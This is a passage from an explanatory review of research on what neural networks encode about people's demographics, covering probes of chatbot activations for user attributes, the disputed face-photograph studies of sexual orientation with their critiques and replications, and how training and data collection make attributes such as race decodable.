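| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi did better than always guessing the largest group only for English proficiency and gender. For most other attributes, it scored close to that baseline because it mostly guessed the largest group itself. It never judged anyone to be over 55. Neplenbroek's team had switched off Kimi's reasoning mode to save computing power, so it may be capable of more. Still, the result suggests that one conversation often contains too little information about its author for any method, including a probe, to infer these attributes well.

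People reveal more over months of use. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to infer each user's age, gender and country from the remaining messages. They didn't probe the model's activations, so a correct answer shows that a model can extract the attribute when asked, but not that it does so during an ordinary chat.

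They report weighted F1, in which larger groups count for more.

| Attribute | Always naming the largest group | Classifier using text features | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age, in four bands | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

For half of the users whose gender or country Llama eventually got right, it had settled on the answer after the first 5% of the history. Country was the easiest attribute to infer, partly because Brazilians often write in Portuguese. Place names may also have helped, as the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed them before the test.

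The age and gender results are closer to Neplenbroek's than they seem. If every group counts equally, as in macro F1, Zaman and Garimella's per-group figures average 0.38 for age and a little over 0.7 for gender. The best probes scored about the same on single conversations, although the datasets and groups differ too much for a close comparison.

Llama correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and it did not place any of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. It placed only 53% of the Pakistani users in Pakistan, and when it named a country outside the study, it usually chose the United States or Britain. In explaining its answers, it often treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man or was in the West. A model's explanations don't necessarily describe how it reached its answers, but these are consistent with the errors.

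Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found a similar default in three small open models. They averaged a compressed version of each model's activations over tens of thousands of conversations. In all three models, probes applied to this average predicted a middle-income man from Europe, though with low confidence. The average partly reflects who wrote those conversations, so the prediction isn't purely an assumption built into the models.

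### Why synthetic conversations give higher scores

The simplest reason is that synthetic users reveal more about themselves than real users do. A language model told to play a retired teacher will usually mention retirement or teaching, while a real retired teacher may only ask for a recipe. The label of a synthetic conversation also describes the instructions that produced it, so the text tends to match the label. A real person's label comes from their self-description, which may not be reflected in anything they typed.

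If the same model writes all the conversations, its habits in imitating old or poor people appear in both the training and the test data. A probe can then score well on new conversations by learning those habits, without learning how old or poor people write. Conversations written by real participants have no common author, and testing on participants who are not in the training data also prevents the probe from relying on the habits of individuals.

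Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained on one kind of text work on another. They wrote cues for 13 attributes, including demographic ones and others such as the user's mood or intent, and added them to the start of everyday requests to make 15,000 messages. Probes trained on these messages reached a macro F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on a mixture of real people's conversations with chatbots and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Probes trained on that mixture scored 0.70 to 0.72 on text of the same kind and 0.58 to 0.72 on the messages with cues.

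Holmov's team labelled the real conversations by asking each model multiple-choice questions about the user and taking its top answer, so the labels record the model's inferences rather than the users' true attributes. A mismatch between the two therefore can't explain the low transfer scores. The scores suggest that a model's activations differ depending on whether the user states an attribute or the model has to infer it.

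This seems to conflict with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that probes transferred from statements to names and jobs. Different measures may explain part of the gap. AUC and Spearman's correlation depend only on how a probe ranks people, whereas F1 also depends on the cut-off it uses to assign them to groups. A probe can rank new users correctly even when its cut-off is badly wrong for them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's test messages were also short and contained a single strong cue, so they were closer to the training data than most real conversations are.

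How much a name reveals also depends on the text around it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) probed Llama-3.2-3B on 2,068 messages that varied in both style (language associated with women or with men) and signature (a woman's or a man's name). At the best layer, the probe identified the style with 98.8% accuracy but the gender of the name with only 71.7%. Features of style can recur throughout a message, whereas a signature appears once. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti got near-perfect scores for names using messages that often contained little besides the name.

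### The user, the topic and other people in the text

A probe for a user's age might actually detect the topic of conversation, just as a probe for a patient's age might detect pacemakers. In the PRISM dataset, younger people talked more about finding a job, women more about recipes and planning celebrations, and men more about artificial intelligence, sport and music. A probe for gender could do better than chance on these conversations by detecting recipes, even if the model represented nothing about the user.

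In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) held the topic constant by having GPT-4o write several versions of each of 50 conversations, with the same topics in the same order. In one version, each of the user's messages contains an indirect cue, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or a piece of teenage slang. In another, neutral remarks replace the cues. Both versions end with the same request for film recommendations. The researchers subtracted the activations at the last token of the neutral version from those at the last token of the version with cues, which removes most of the effect of the topic and leaves the effect of the cues. The drawback is that the conversations are again synthetic.

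A probe may also pick up the attributes of other people mentioned in the text. If a user asks for help with a speech for their grandmother's birthday, a probe that responds to any mention of old age would wrongly classify the user as old. A high score on role-played conversations doesn't rule this out, because in most of them the user is probably the only person whose age or class comes up.

To keep their probes from merely detecting words such as "rich", Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added decoys to their training messages. Each message also mentions somebody with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe that only looked for the word "rich" would fail, because the word appears in messages from both rich and poor users. They then tested the probes on harder messages, including one in which the user is six months pregnant and describes a poor Black man who gave up his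 seat at a bus stop. To identify the user's gender, a probe has to rely on the pregnancy rather than the man's gender. The probes still did well on such messages.

The models must therefore represent who has which attribute, at least when the text states it. The tests with names, jobs and hobbies are weaker evidence of this, because the cue always concerned the user. The probe might give much the same result for "my sister is a nurse" as for "I'm a nurse", in which case it would be detecting the word's associations rather than anything the model has inferred about the user.

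*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a forum post, describes another check, in which the user changes partway through a conversation. It used probes for age trained on conversations that GPT-3.5 had written. When the text announced that someone else had taken over, the probes' reading moved to the new user's age group at once. Without an announcement, the change usually took about one turn. The old user's messages were still in the context, so the reading can't be a simple tally of words over the whole conversation, though it could be a tally of the most recent ones.

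Sometimes the sensitive attribute belongs to a person described in the text rather than to its writer. When a hospital uses a language model to summarise medical notes, for example, the clinician writes the notes but the patient is at risk. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied whether the model's activations reveal the patient's race as recorded by the hospital. They were concerned that a hospital might restrict access to the notes but store or share activations computed from them. They examined both the original Llama 3.1 8B and a version they had trained to summarise hospital stays. Neither model was given the race field from the patient's record. They trained probes on 20,000 cases and tested them on 2,500, with five racial groups in equal numbers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20.

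Linear probes on the original model reached an accuracy of about 0.23 at the last token and about 0.32 when the activations were averaged over all tokens. Averaging can combine weak signals from many words, even if the model never combines them at the last token, where it starts to write. Studies that probe only the last token may therefore underestimate how much can be recovered from the full set of activations.

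Some of the signal is in the clinicians' own writing. A classifier that Liu's team trained on human-written summaries, without the activations, predicted race with an accuracy of 0.298. In a separate test, the averaged activations were highly predictive of recorded gender, which is unsurprising because a clinical note may call the patient "he" or "she".

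## What does the evidence on sexual orientation show?

Sexual orientation is the most disputed of the attributes researchers have tried to read from a network. People can usually tell a stranger's age and sex from a photograph, but they are poor at guessing from a face whether someone is gay. A network that revealed sexual orientation could also endanger people, since some countries punish gay sex with death.

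The dispute began with Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski's *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation* (2018). They collected 35,326 photographs from a US dating website, all of White people, and labelled each person gay or straight by the sex of the partner they were looking for. They ran the photographs through VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities. It turns each face into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski compressed these to 500 and fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe that converts a weighted sum of those 500 numbers into a probability.

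The probe reached an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women from one photograph per person, and 0.91 and 0.83, respectively, from five. Human judges who saw the same kind of photographs scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

Newspapers called this an artificial "gaydar". In an *Author Note* on the study, Kosinski and Wang reply that they built no such tool. They say they only showed that the embeddings (the numbers an existing face-recognition network produces) differ between gay and straight people, so that orientation can be decoded from them.

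### From pairs to individuals

An AUC of 0.81 means that the probe ranks the gay man higher in 81% of pairs of one gay and one straight man. Outside the laboratory, the probe would not be given such pairs, and most people are straight.

Suppose that 5% of a population is gay, and that a classifier correctly labels 80% of gay people (its sensitivity) and 80% of straight people (its specificity). Out of 1,000 people, 50 are gay, and the classifier flags 40 of them as gay. It also flags 190 of the 950 straight people. Only 40 of the 230 people it flags (17%) are gay.

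Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, give the general formula. If *p* is the share of gay people, α the sensitivity and β the specificity, the chance that a flagged person is gay is

*p*α / (*p*α + (1 − *p*)(1 − β)).

If 4% of people are gay and a classifier correctly labels 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people, 27% of those it flags as gay will be gay. Even a classifier that identified every gay person would have to label about 96% of straight people correctly for half of those it flagged to be gay.

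The 80% in the first example also overstates the probe's accuracy. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 73%. At 5% prevalence, only 13% of the flagged men would be gay.

Kosinski and Wang accept the arithmetic but point out that an attacker can choose a stricter cut-off. They describe a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, ranked by a classifier with an AUC of 0.91. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, compared with 7 in a random 100, and nine of the top ten are gay. Low prevalence therefore doesn't make such a classifier harmless, because a government could use a shortlist even if it contained many mistakes. But the example relies on five photographs of each man and assumes that the probe works as well on the general population as on users of a dating site.

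### Grooming, angle and face shape

Wang and Kosinski attributed part of the signal to face shape. On average, gay men in their sample had narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and lesbians had larger jaws than straight women. Wang and Kosinski linked these differences to prenatal hormone theory, the idea that unusual exposure to male hormones before birth influences both facial features and sexual orientation.

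In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed that the probe was mostly detecting how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians, gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people, and young straight men had more facial hair than young gay men.

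They then tried to guess orientation from the answers alone. Given one straight woman and one lesbian, they guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, or flipped a coin if both or neither did, and were right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on topics such as hair length, lipstick and working outdoors, raised this to 70%, close to the 71% that Wang and Kosinski got from photographs. Guessing from height, a physical difference, was right only 51% of the time.

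This shows that grooming could produce a score like the one for women, but not that it produced that score. The essay gives no comparable figure for men, whose score was higher.

Kosinski and Wang report that the outline of the face alone, which glasses and eyeshadow can't change, predicted sexual orientation with an AUC above 0.70 for men and above 0.60 for women. Critics suggest that camera angle may explain this result. A photograph taken from below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose, and they suspect that straight men hold the phone lower and straight women hold it higher.

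VGG-Face's output appears to encode facial expression and head angle. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite tests in which Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, used it to tell smiling faces from neutral ones with 92% accuracy and to identify faces turned to the right with 100% accuracy on 576 images. Other face-recognition embeddings also reveal glasses, beards and the angle of the head. These results cast doubt on Kosinski and Wang's further argument that VGG-Face captures little about such changeable features because it was trained to match different photographs of the same person, and so to focus on fixed features.

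The hormonal explanation has the weakest support. According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Wang and Kosinski measured the femininity of a face by training a second classifier to tell men from women and using its estimate of how likely the face was to be female. But such a classifier can use make-up as well as jaw shape. The survey also found that gay men in their forties had as much facial hair as straight men of the same age, which fits fashion better than hormones. Gelman and colleagues, who don't dispute the classification results, conclude that the data provide no evidence about the origins of sexual orientation. Kosinski and Wang now say that their study was never about those origins, although they wrote in the 2018 paper that its findings advanced the understanding of them.

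Another problem is that the photographs came from a dating site, where people want potential partners to know their orientation and may dress and pose accordingly. Kosinski and Wang answer that the probe did about as well on Facebook photographs. Gelman and colleagues describe the Facebook result as somewhat worse, and note that the gay men in that sample had "liked" pages such as "Gay and fabulous", so they were also open about their orientation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people identified gay men from Facebook photographs with about 58% accuracy, but only 52% when the men's friends had posted the pictures.

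### Two replications

Two researchers repeated the experiment with new photographs. Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) used 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. Dawei Wang's dissertation *Where Do We Come From?* (2022) used 31,762 photographs of White users of a US dating site. Both studies used VGG-Face with logistic regression.

| Study | Photographs per person | AUC, men | AUC, women |
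|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | 1 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Wang and Kosinski | 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Leuner | 1 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner | 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Dawei Wang | All available | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Dawei Wang | 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The basic finding holds up, since every score is well above 0.5, but the details differ. Leuner's probe did better on women than on men, the reverse of the original result. The outline of the face was one of the best predictors in the original study but among the worst in Leuner's.

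Leuner also tested some of the critics' explanations one at a time. When half the men in each group had facial hair, the AUC for men fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Balancing the groups for glasses gave the same result. The up-and-down angle of the head correlated only weakly with orientation, at 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. Leuner then ran the classifiers on the critics' self-portraits, in which each person posed once in a stereotypically straight style and once in a stereotypically gay one. The predicted label never changed, but there were only three people. As with race in X-rays, no single cue seems to explain the result, though a combination of many might.

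Leuner shrank each photograph to 5 by 5 pixels, which removed almost all facial detail, and fitted a logistic regression to the 75 colour values (three per pixel) without using VGG-Face. It predicted sexual orientation with an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women. A classifier that used only the positions of facial features, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, had AUCs of 0.62 and 0.72.

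Part of the explanation may be where Leuner's photographs came from. All the photographs of straight people came from one website. About 90% of the gay men's photographs that Leuner downloaded came from a second site, for gay men only, and 93% of the lesbians' came from a third. If the sites compressed images differently, which Leuner says is possible, a classifier could predict orientation well by recognising the website.

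Leuner also appears to have split the data by photograph rather than by person, so pictures of the same person could be in both the training and test sets. Glocker's team avoided this mistake with patients' scans. It is especially risky with a face-recognition network, which is designed to produce similar embeddings for the same person. It could affect the scores for three photographs most, because everyone included in those scores has several pictures in the data.

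Dawei Wang's study avoids both problems by using photographs from one website and keeping all of a person's photographs on the same side of each training/test split. He first tried to predict sexual orientation from 12 measurements of features such as expression, head angle and glasses, which gave an AUC of 0.61 for women and 0.55 for men. He then covered the centre of every photograph with increasingly large rectangles, refitting the probe each time. The probe still beat chance when only a thin border, 3.3% of the image, was visible.

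Kosinski and Wang had published heatmaps in which their classifier relied on the face and not the background. This is compatible with Dawei Wang's finding that the borders contain a signal. His probe was fitted only to borders, so the test doesn't show that a probe with the whole face available relies on that signal.

His brightness measurements test the hormonal explanation more directly. Wang and Kosinski had noticed that gay men's faces looked lighter, and suggested that testosterone darkens the skin. In the new sample, gay men's photographs were brighter than straight men's in both the face and the background, by a similar amount. Lesbians' photographs were darker than straight women's in both regions. Hormones can't affect the background, so lighting, filters or the choice of location are more likely causes. In the journal version, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose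 Sexual Orientation* (Wang, 2022), he reports that the average brightness of red, green and blue was enough to classify orientation. Leuner's single-pixel version of that test had performed barely better than chance.

Kosinski has since put more weight on such factors. In an interview with Simmons (2021), mainly about a later study of political views, he said that facial images contain many things that are not biological, including self-presentation and image quality. He and Wang also maintain that the threat to privacy is the same whatever the cause, because people make many grooming choices without thinking and can't easily stop. Dawei Wang's results support them on this point, because someone who blurs or covers their face in a photograph may still reveal their orientation.

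### Guessing orientation from text

*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar test with writing. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words per person from essays in 2012 OkCupid dating profiles and asked it to choose a label, such as "straight", "bisexual" or "gay". They recorded the probability the model gave each label. Most runs used 300 profiles.

| Attribute | Always naming the largest group | GPT-3.5 |
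|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% |
| Age (30 or under, or over 30) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

Orientation is the only attribute for which GPT-3.5 was less accurate than the baseline. If 93% of the writers were straight, gay and bisexual writers can account for at most 7 points of its 33% error rate, so straight writers wrongly labelled gay or bisexual must make up at least 26% of the sample. The base-rate problem therefore also arises in this real sample, where at best about one in five of the people GPT-3.5 labelled gay or bisexual really were.

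Low accuracy could also come from a badly placed cut-off. The researchers' main measure, the Brier score, avoids that problem by adding up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored 0.42 for orientation, and 0.18 after the researchers rescaled its probabilities to match how often it was right. The rescaled score clearly beats their stated baseline of 0.29, but if 93% of the writers were straight, predicting the population's proportions for every writer would score about 0.13. The published baselines are inconsistent, and it is unclear whether GPT-3.5 extracted anything useful about orientation.

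The essays were also an easy test in some ways. The researchers removed profiles containing words that revealed the writer's gender but did nothing similar for orientation, so some writers may have stated it outright. Dating profiles describe their authors, unlike most messages to a chatbot. GPT-3.5 may also have seen the profiles in training. To check this for gender, the researchers tested it on newer student essays on set topics, where its accuracy was 80%, compared with about 90% on the profiles.

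Most importantly, the experiment, like Zaman and Garimella's test, measures what a model answers when asked, not what it represents in an ordinary chat. A model that answers wrongly may still have a representation that a probe could read. Very little work seems to have looked for one. Studies of user models have concentrated on attributes such as age, gender, education and class, and no well-known probe reads the user's sexual orientation from a language model's activations.

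### Does a face network have a feature for orientation?

Probes can decode sexual orientation from VGG-Face's embeddings of face photographs that people chose for a dating site. It is much less clear that training on faces made orientation more decodable. Leuner's 75 colour values came straight from the image, so they provide a rough baseline for what can be decoded without that training. VGG-Face beat them by only 0.05 for both men and women, on photographs whose source website may itself have revealed the person's orientation.

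A probe can also score well when no part of the network responds to orientation itself. A logistic regression can combine small weights for glasses, brightness and a smile. The embedding may encode each of these for separate reasons, and the combination may exist only in the probe. None of these experiments changed that combination inside VGG-Face to test whether the network uses it to recognise people.

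A more convincing experiment would use photographs that the researchers took themselves, with the same camera, lighting and angle, and without glasses or make-up. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which human judges did no better than chance under such conditions. If a probe still worked on people it was not trained on, the signal would have to come from the faces rather than from how people present them in photographs. The signal might still reflect how masculine or feminine a face looks, and many straight people have faces that are unusual for their sex.

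## Why do these representations arise?

It is unclear whether training VGG-Face to recognise celebrities made sexual orientation any easier to decode, and the same is true of age, sex and race in other networks. A network might encode an attribute because training introduced the information, or only because training never removed it. Researchers have proposed several explanations. More than one can apply to the same network, and different attributes may need different ones.

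### Information that training never removes

One possibility is that networks fail to discard information in the input. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. If a network is trained to diagnose patients and its diagnosis is right, the loss is the same whether or not the representation also reveals the patient's sex, so training does nothing to remove that information. Training removes information only when keeping it leads to errors. This is a likely reason why the face-recognition networks that Dhar's team followed lost information about head angle during training.

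This explanation is incomplete, because training can also add information that was not there before, most clearly in language models. If it were complete, an attribute would be about as decodable before training as after it, and some evidence does point that way. Glocker's team could predict race from an untrained network, and Terhörst's team could predict hair colour and glasses from face-recognition templates, although people can change both.

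### Features that serve many tasks

A network trained to tell men from women may learn to detect edges, skin tones and the shapes of jaws and noses, which also help to tell races apart. Song and Shmatikov looked for such shared features by training pairs of networks on the same photographs. One network in each pair learned to predict gender and the other the sensitive attribute, which was race in UTKFace and identity in FaceScrub. They compared the two networks layer by layer with a measure called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA).

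Two networks can hold the same information in different activations, so comparing activations one by one would miss it. CKA instead compares how each network relates the images to one another. Let *X* be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each image and each column's average subtracted, and let *Y* be the same for a layer of the other network. Then *XX*ᵀ lists how similar every image is to every other image according to the first layer, and *YY*ᵀ does so for the second. CKA is

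⟨*XX*ᵀ, *YY*ᵀ⟩ / (‖*XX*ᵀ‖ ‖*YY*ᵀ‖),

where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. The result is 1 if both layers find the same images similar to the same degree, and close to 0 if their similarities are unrelated.

The early layers of the paired networks were very similar, and this similarity appeared very early in training. Early layers of one network had little in common with late layers of the other. On FaceScrub, the late layers were also similar.

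These results fit the idea of general features, but they have other possible causes. Early layers apply only a few operations to the pixels, so two networks that process the same photographs might have similar early layers even before training. Comparing two untrained networks would show how much of the similarity exists without training, but Song and Shmatikov don't report this comparison. The late layers on FaceScrub may be similar because a person's identity determines their gender label, so a network that learns to recognise identities also learns what it needs to predict gender.

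The gender classifiers trained on faces of a single race are a better test, because training can't have rewarded them for detecting race when it didn't vary. A probe still predicted race from them with about 61% to 62% accuracy, almost as well as from the classifier trained on all races. The probe must have used either features learned for gender or information that passed through from the pixels. Reusing a gender classifier's early layers to predict race gave a small gain, which suggests that the learned features played some part.

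Song and Shmatikov conjecture that a network learns such general features, even when it only has to choose between two answers, partly because its training data is varied. They trained one gender classifier on photographs of 50 people and another on the same number of photographs of 500 people. The classifier trained on 500 people ended up further from its random starting state, as measured by CKA. With 50 people, a network might rely on a few details that happen to separate those men and women, but with 500 it needs features that work for many faces. This evidence is indirect, because a representation can change more without revealing more about race or identity. Probes on the two classifiers would have tested the conjecture directly.

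General features may also explain why race can be decoded from the chest X-ray embeddings of DINOv2, which was trained on general images.

### Attributes that are part of the target

Sometimes a network encodes an attribute because it helps with the task. Age and sex, for example, help distinguish one face from another. If this explanation is right, networks should retain such attributes through training better than attributes the task requires them to ignore. Dhar's team found this pattern.

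Anatomy can create the same overlap in medicine. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) point out that the heart changes with age and differs between the sexes, but its usual measurements vary little by race. A network that measures the heart would therefore encode something about age and sex as a by-product, but much less about race.

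Their results fit this. They trained networks to predict demographics from heart ultrasound videos recorded at Stanford, then tested them on new patients at Stanford and at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles.

| Attribute | New patients at Stanford | Patients at Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Race, each of three groups against the rest (AUC) | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.71 |
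| Age (average error) | 7.4 years | 9.3 years |

As with the X-ray networks trained to predict race, these figures show what the videos contain and not what a diagnostic network would encode.

### Attributes associated with the target

An attribute can also be associated with the target without being part of it. If a disease is more common in one racial group, then even a network that detects the disease and nothing else will reveal something about race. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, set this out formally. Let π be the share of a group that has the disease. If the disease looks the same in every group, the distribution of the representation *z* within a group is

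*p*(*z* | group) = π *p*(*z* | ill) + (1 − π) *p*(*z* | healthy).

Groups with different values of π are different mixtures of the same two distributions, and a probe can detect the difference.

Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have the disease, and the representation is a single number, 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. If we pick one person from each group, the chance that only the person from the first group is ill is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The chance of a tie is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. The AUC for predicting the group counts ties as half, so it is 0.27 + 0.33 = 0.60. In general, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference in prevalence, so a single disease would have to be 50 percentage points more common in one group to produce an AUC of 0.75.

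Several diseases together can predict a patient's race better than one, but differences in recorded diagnoses probably explain only part of the signal in X-ray models. Duffy and colleagues predicted whether patients were White from recorded conditions alone, such as high blood pressure and diabetes, with an AUC of 0.62. Gichoya and colleagues got at most 0.61 from diagnoses alone. Linear probes on the three X-ray models that Askari and Golnari tested scored higher, from 0.68 to 0.78. However, the datasets differ, and a scan may also show how severe a disease is or show illnesses missing from the records.

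Experiments by Parikh and colleagues also suggest that models encode more than the target. If a representation contained only the target, a probe could not predict which group each person belonged to among people with the same outcome. The researchers tested this on models trained in the ordinary way on tables of personal data, for example to predict income. On four such datasets, probes scored between 0.62 and 0.99 among people with the same outcome, where guessing gives about 0.5.

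Training can also reward a network for detecting the attribute itself. If older patients have a disease more often, age is a useful hint when an image is ambiguous, and training will strengthen features that indicate age. Whether diagnostic networks depend on such shortcuts is a separate question. Shortcuts can't fully explain why attributes become decodable, because the gender classifiers trained on a single race had no association between race and gender to exploit.

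### Predicting the next word

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers train language models to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. The next word is associated with almost everything about the writer. The loss for each word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the next word must be either "mother" or "father", and refers to the writer. A model with no information about the writer gives each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If a model can infer the writer's sex from earlier sentences with 90% confidence, and is right nine times out of ten, its average loss is 0.33.

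Knowing the author also helps to predict real text. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a separate copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on the works of each of eight authors. The copy trained on an author always predicted that author's unseen text with a lower loss than the other copies did. Because the models were separate, the experiment doesn't show that a single model trained on everybody's text infers who is writing.

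Most words depend very little on the writer's age or sex, so the benefit of encoding these attributes for predicting each word must be small, and a model might need a lot of text to learn from it. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested versions of RoBERTa trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. RoBERTa is a language model that learns by filling in missing words. The researchers averaged each version's activations over a product review or social media post, then trained a small neural network to predict the writer's gender or age group from the average.

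Averaged over the datasets, the F1 score rose by about 5 points between 1 million and 1 billion words of training text and by another 8.6 points between 1 billion and 30 billion, with no sign of levelling off. Models needed much less text to learn a control task, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The second increase may be due as much to the kind of text as to the amount. The models trained on up to 1 billion words used Wikipedia and self-published books, while the one trained on 30 billion also used news and web pages, which are more like reviews and posts.

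Even so, the increase is evidence against the idea that these models encode the attributes only because they don't discard information from their input. If that were the only reason, more training text would make no difference. Lauscher and colleagues also probed models that had received further training on other tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. This training didn't make the author's age or gender easier to decode, and sometimes made them harder to decode, mostly in the last 5 to 10 layers. That would make sense if the information had helped the models predict missing words but didn't help with the new tasks.

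Models that are better at language don't always encode more about a text's author. The newer DeBERTa v3 beat RoBERTa by almost 7 points on the grammar task but had no clear advantage in predicting the author's gender or age.

### When the representations appear

Some researchers have followed models through training by testing checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on about 90 million words from Wikipedia, making 40 passes through the text. They probed its word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the model considers context. A linear probe that separated female words such as "she" from male words such as "he" was about 85% accurate after the first pass and 93% after the third.

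One number in the embedding came to carry most of this information. At first, that number alone separated the words no better than guessing, but after about four passes through the training text it did so with roughly 90% accuracy. Training must have created this distinction, because a word's embedding starts out as random numbers. Job titles also became associated with a gender. "Nurse" became associated with women earlier than "receptionist" did, perhaps because "nurse" appeared 783 times in the text and "receptionist" only 66 times.

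In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints of much larger models. They counted how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence that fits a stereotype than to a paired sentence that contradicts it. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest during the first 7% of pre-training and then stayed fairly stable. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that gender bias was less steady in two older models.

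None of these checkpoint studies measured what a model encodes about the person writing. Gendered words and common stereotypes appear often and help with many predictions, so a model can learn them quickly. The effect of an author's age on their writing is much subtler. A model may therefore associate nurses with women long before it can infer much about who wrote a text.

### Patterns in the training text

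If models learn these associations from text, their inferences about users should match their training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this with OLMo2, the only one of their four models with a public training corpus. From a sample of 10 billion tokens, they took up to a thousand passages about each occupation and sport they studied, and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing the job or playing the sport. The share of women in these passages correlated with the gender that their probe read from OLMo2 when a user mentioned the same job or sport, at 0.795 for occupations and 0.776 for sports.

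Bouchaud and Ramaciotti warn that this correlation doesn't establish that the text caused the representations. It also doesn't show that the model learned to guess who is writing, since the passages could describe a nurse without being written by one. The model might have learned the association by predicting "she" in sentences about nurses, then applied it to users who say they are nurses.

Yahia and colleagues calculated how much more often stereotyped word pairs occurred together in the training text than chance would predict, and compared this with each model's preferences. The two were not positively correlated before training, but there was a consistently significant positive correlation from step 2,000 onwards.

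A comparison of 25 models that differed only in their training data comes closer to a test of cause and effect. Removing text from Reddit brought the models' gender preferences closer to even on both benchmarks, but it moved their racial preferences up on one benchmark and down on the other. Ten models trained on the same data also varied by 19 percentage points on stereotypes about physical appearance because they started from different random points. The training text affects what a model learns, but counting the words in it is not enough to predict the result.

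Later training can change a model's assumptions in ways that are even harder to trace to the text. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender the prompt didn't give. Training on example conversations multiplied the odds of the worker being a woman by 2.3, and by the end of the later training stages the odds were 3.1 times those of the original model. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men in the example conversations, a difference that Gadhia and colleagues conclude is too small to explain the change. Most of the 15 occupations also appeared there mainly in connection with men.

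### Traces of data collection

The last explanation is data collection. A medical scan reflects not only the patient's body but also the machine, its settings, the patient's position and the hospital's choice of whom to scan. If any of these differs between racial groups, a network can encode race without detecting any difference between bodies.

One such trace is the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam passes from back to front in a standard chest X-ray, but often from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand. In a dataset described in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9% of the X-rays of White patients were front-to-back, compared with 68.9% for Black patients. A representation that contained only the direction would separate these groups with an AUC of about 0.54, by the rule for prevalence above, so it would reveal very little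 about race.

Encoding the direction of the X-ray beam could help a network diagnose disease, though. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, an analysis of 112,104 chest X-rays, found that the odds of a label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were more than three times as high in front-to-back images. A network could therefore learn the direction because it is associated with disease, and in doing so encode a little information about race.

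Lotter showed in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) that the way hospitals take and process X-rays influences the predictions of networks trained to recognise race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues found in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023) that race could be predicted from the number of pixels at each brightness, with no information about shape. Brightness depends on the body as well as on the machine and processing, so the information about race could come from either source.

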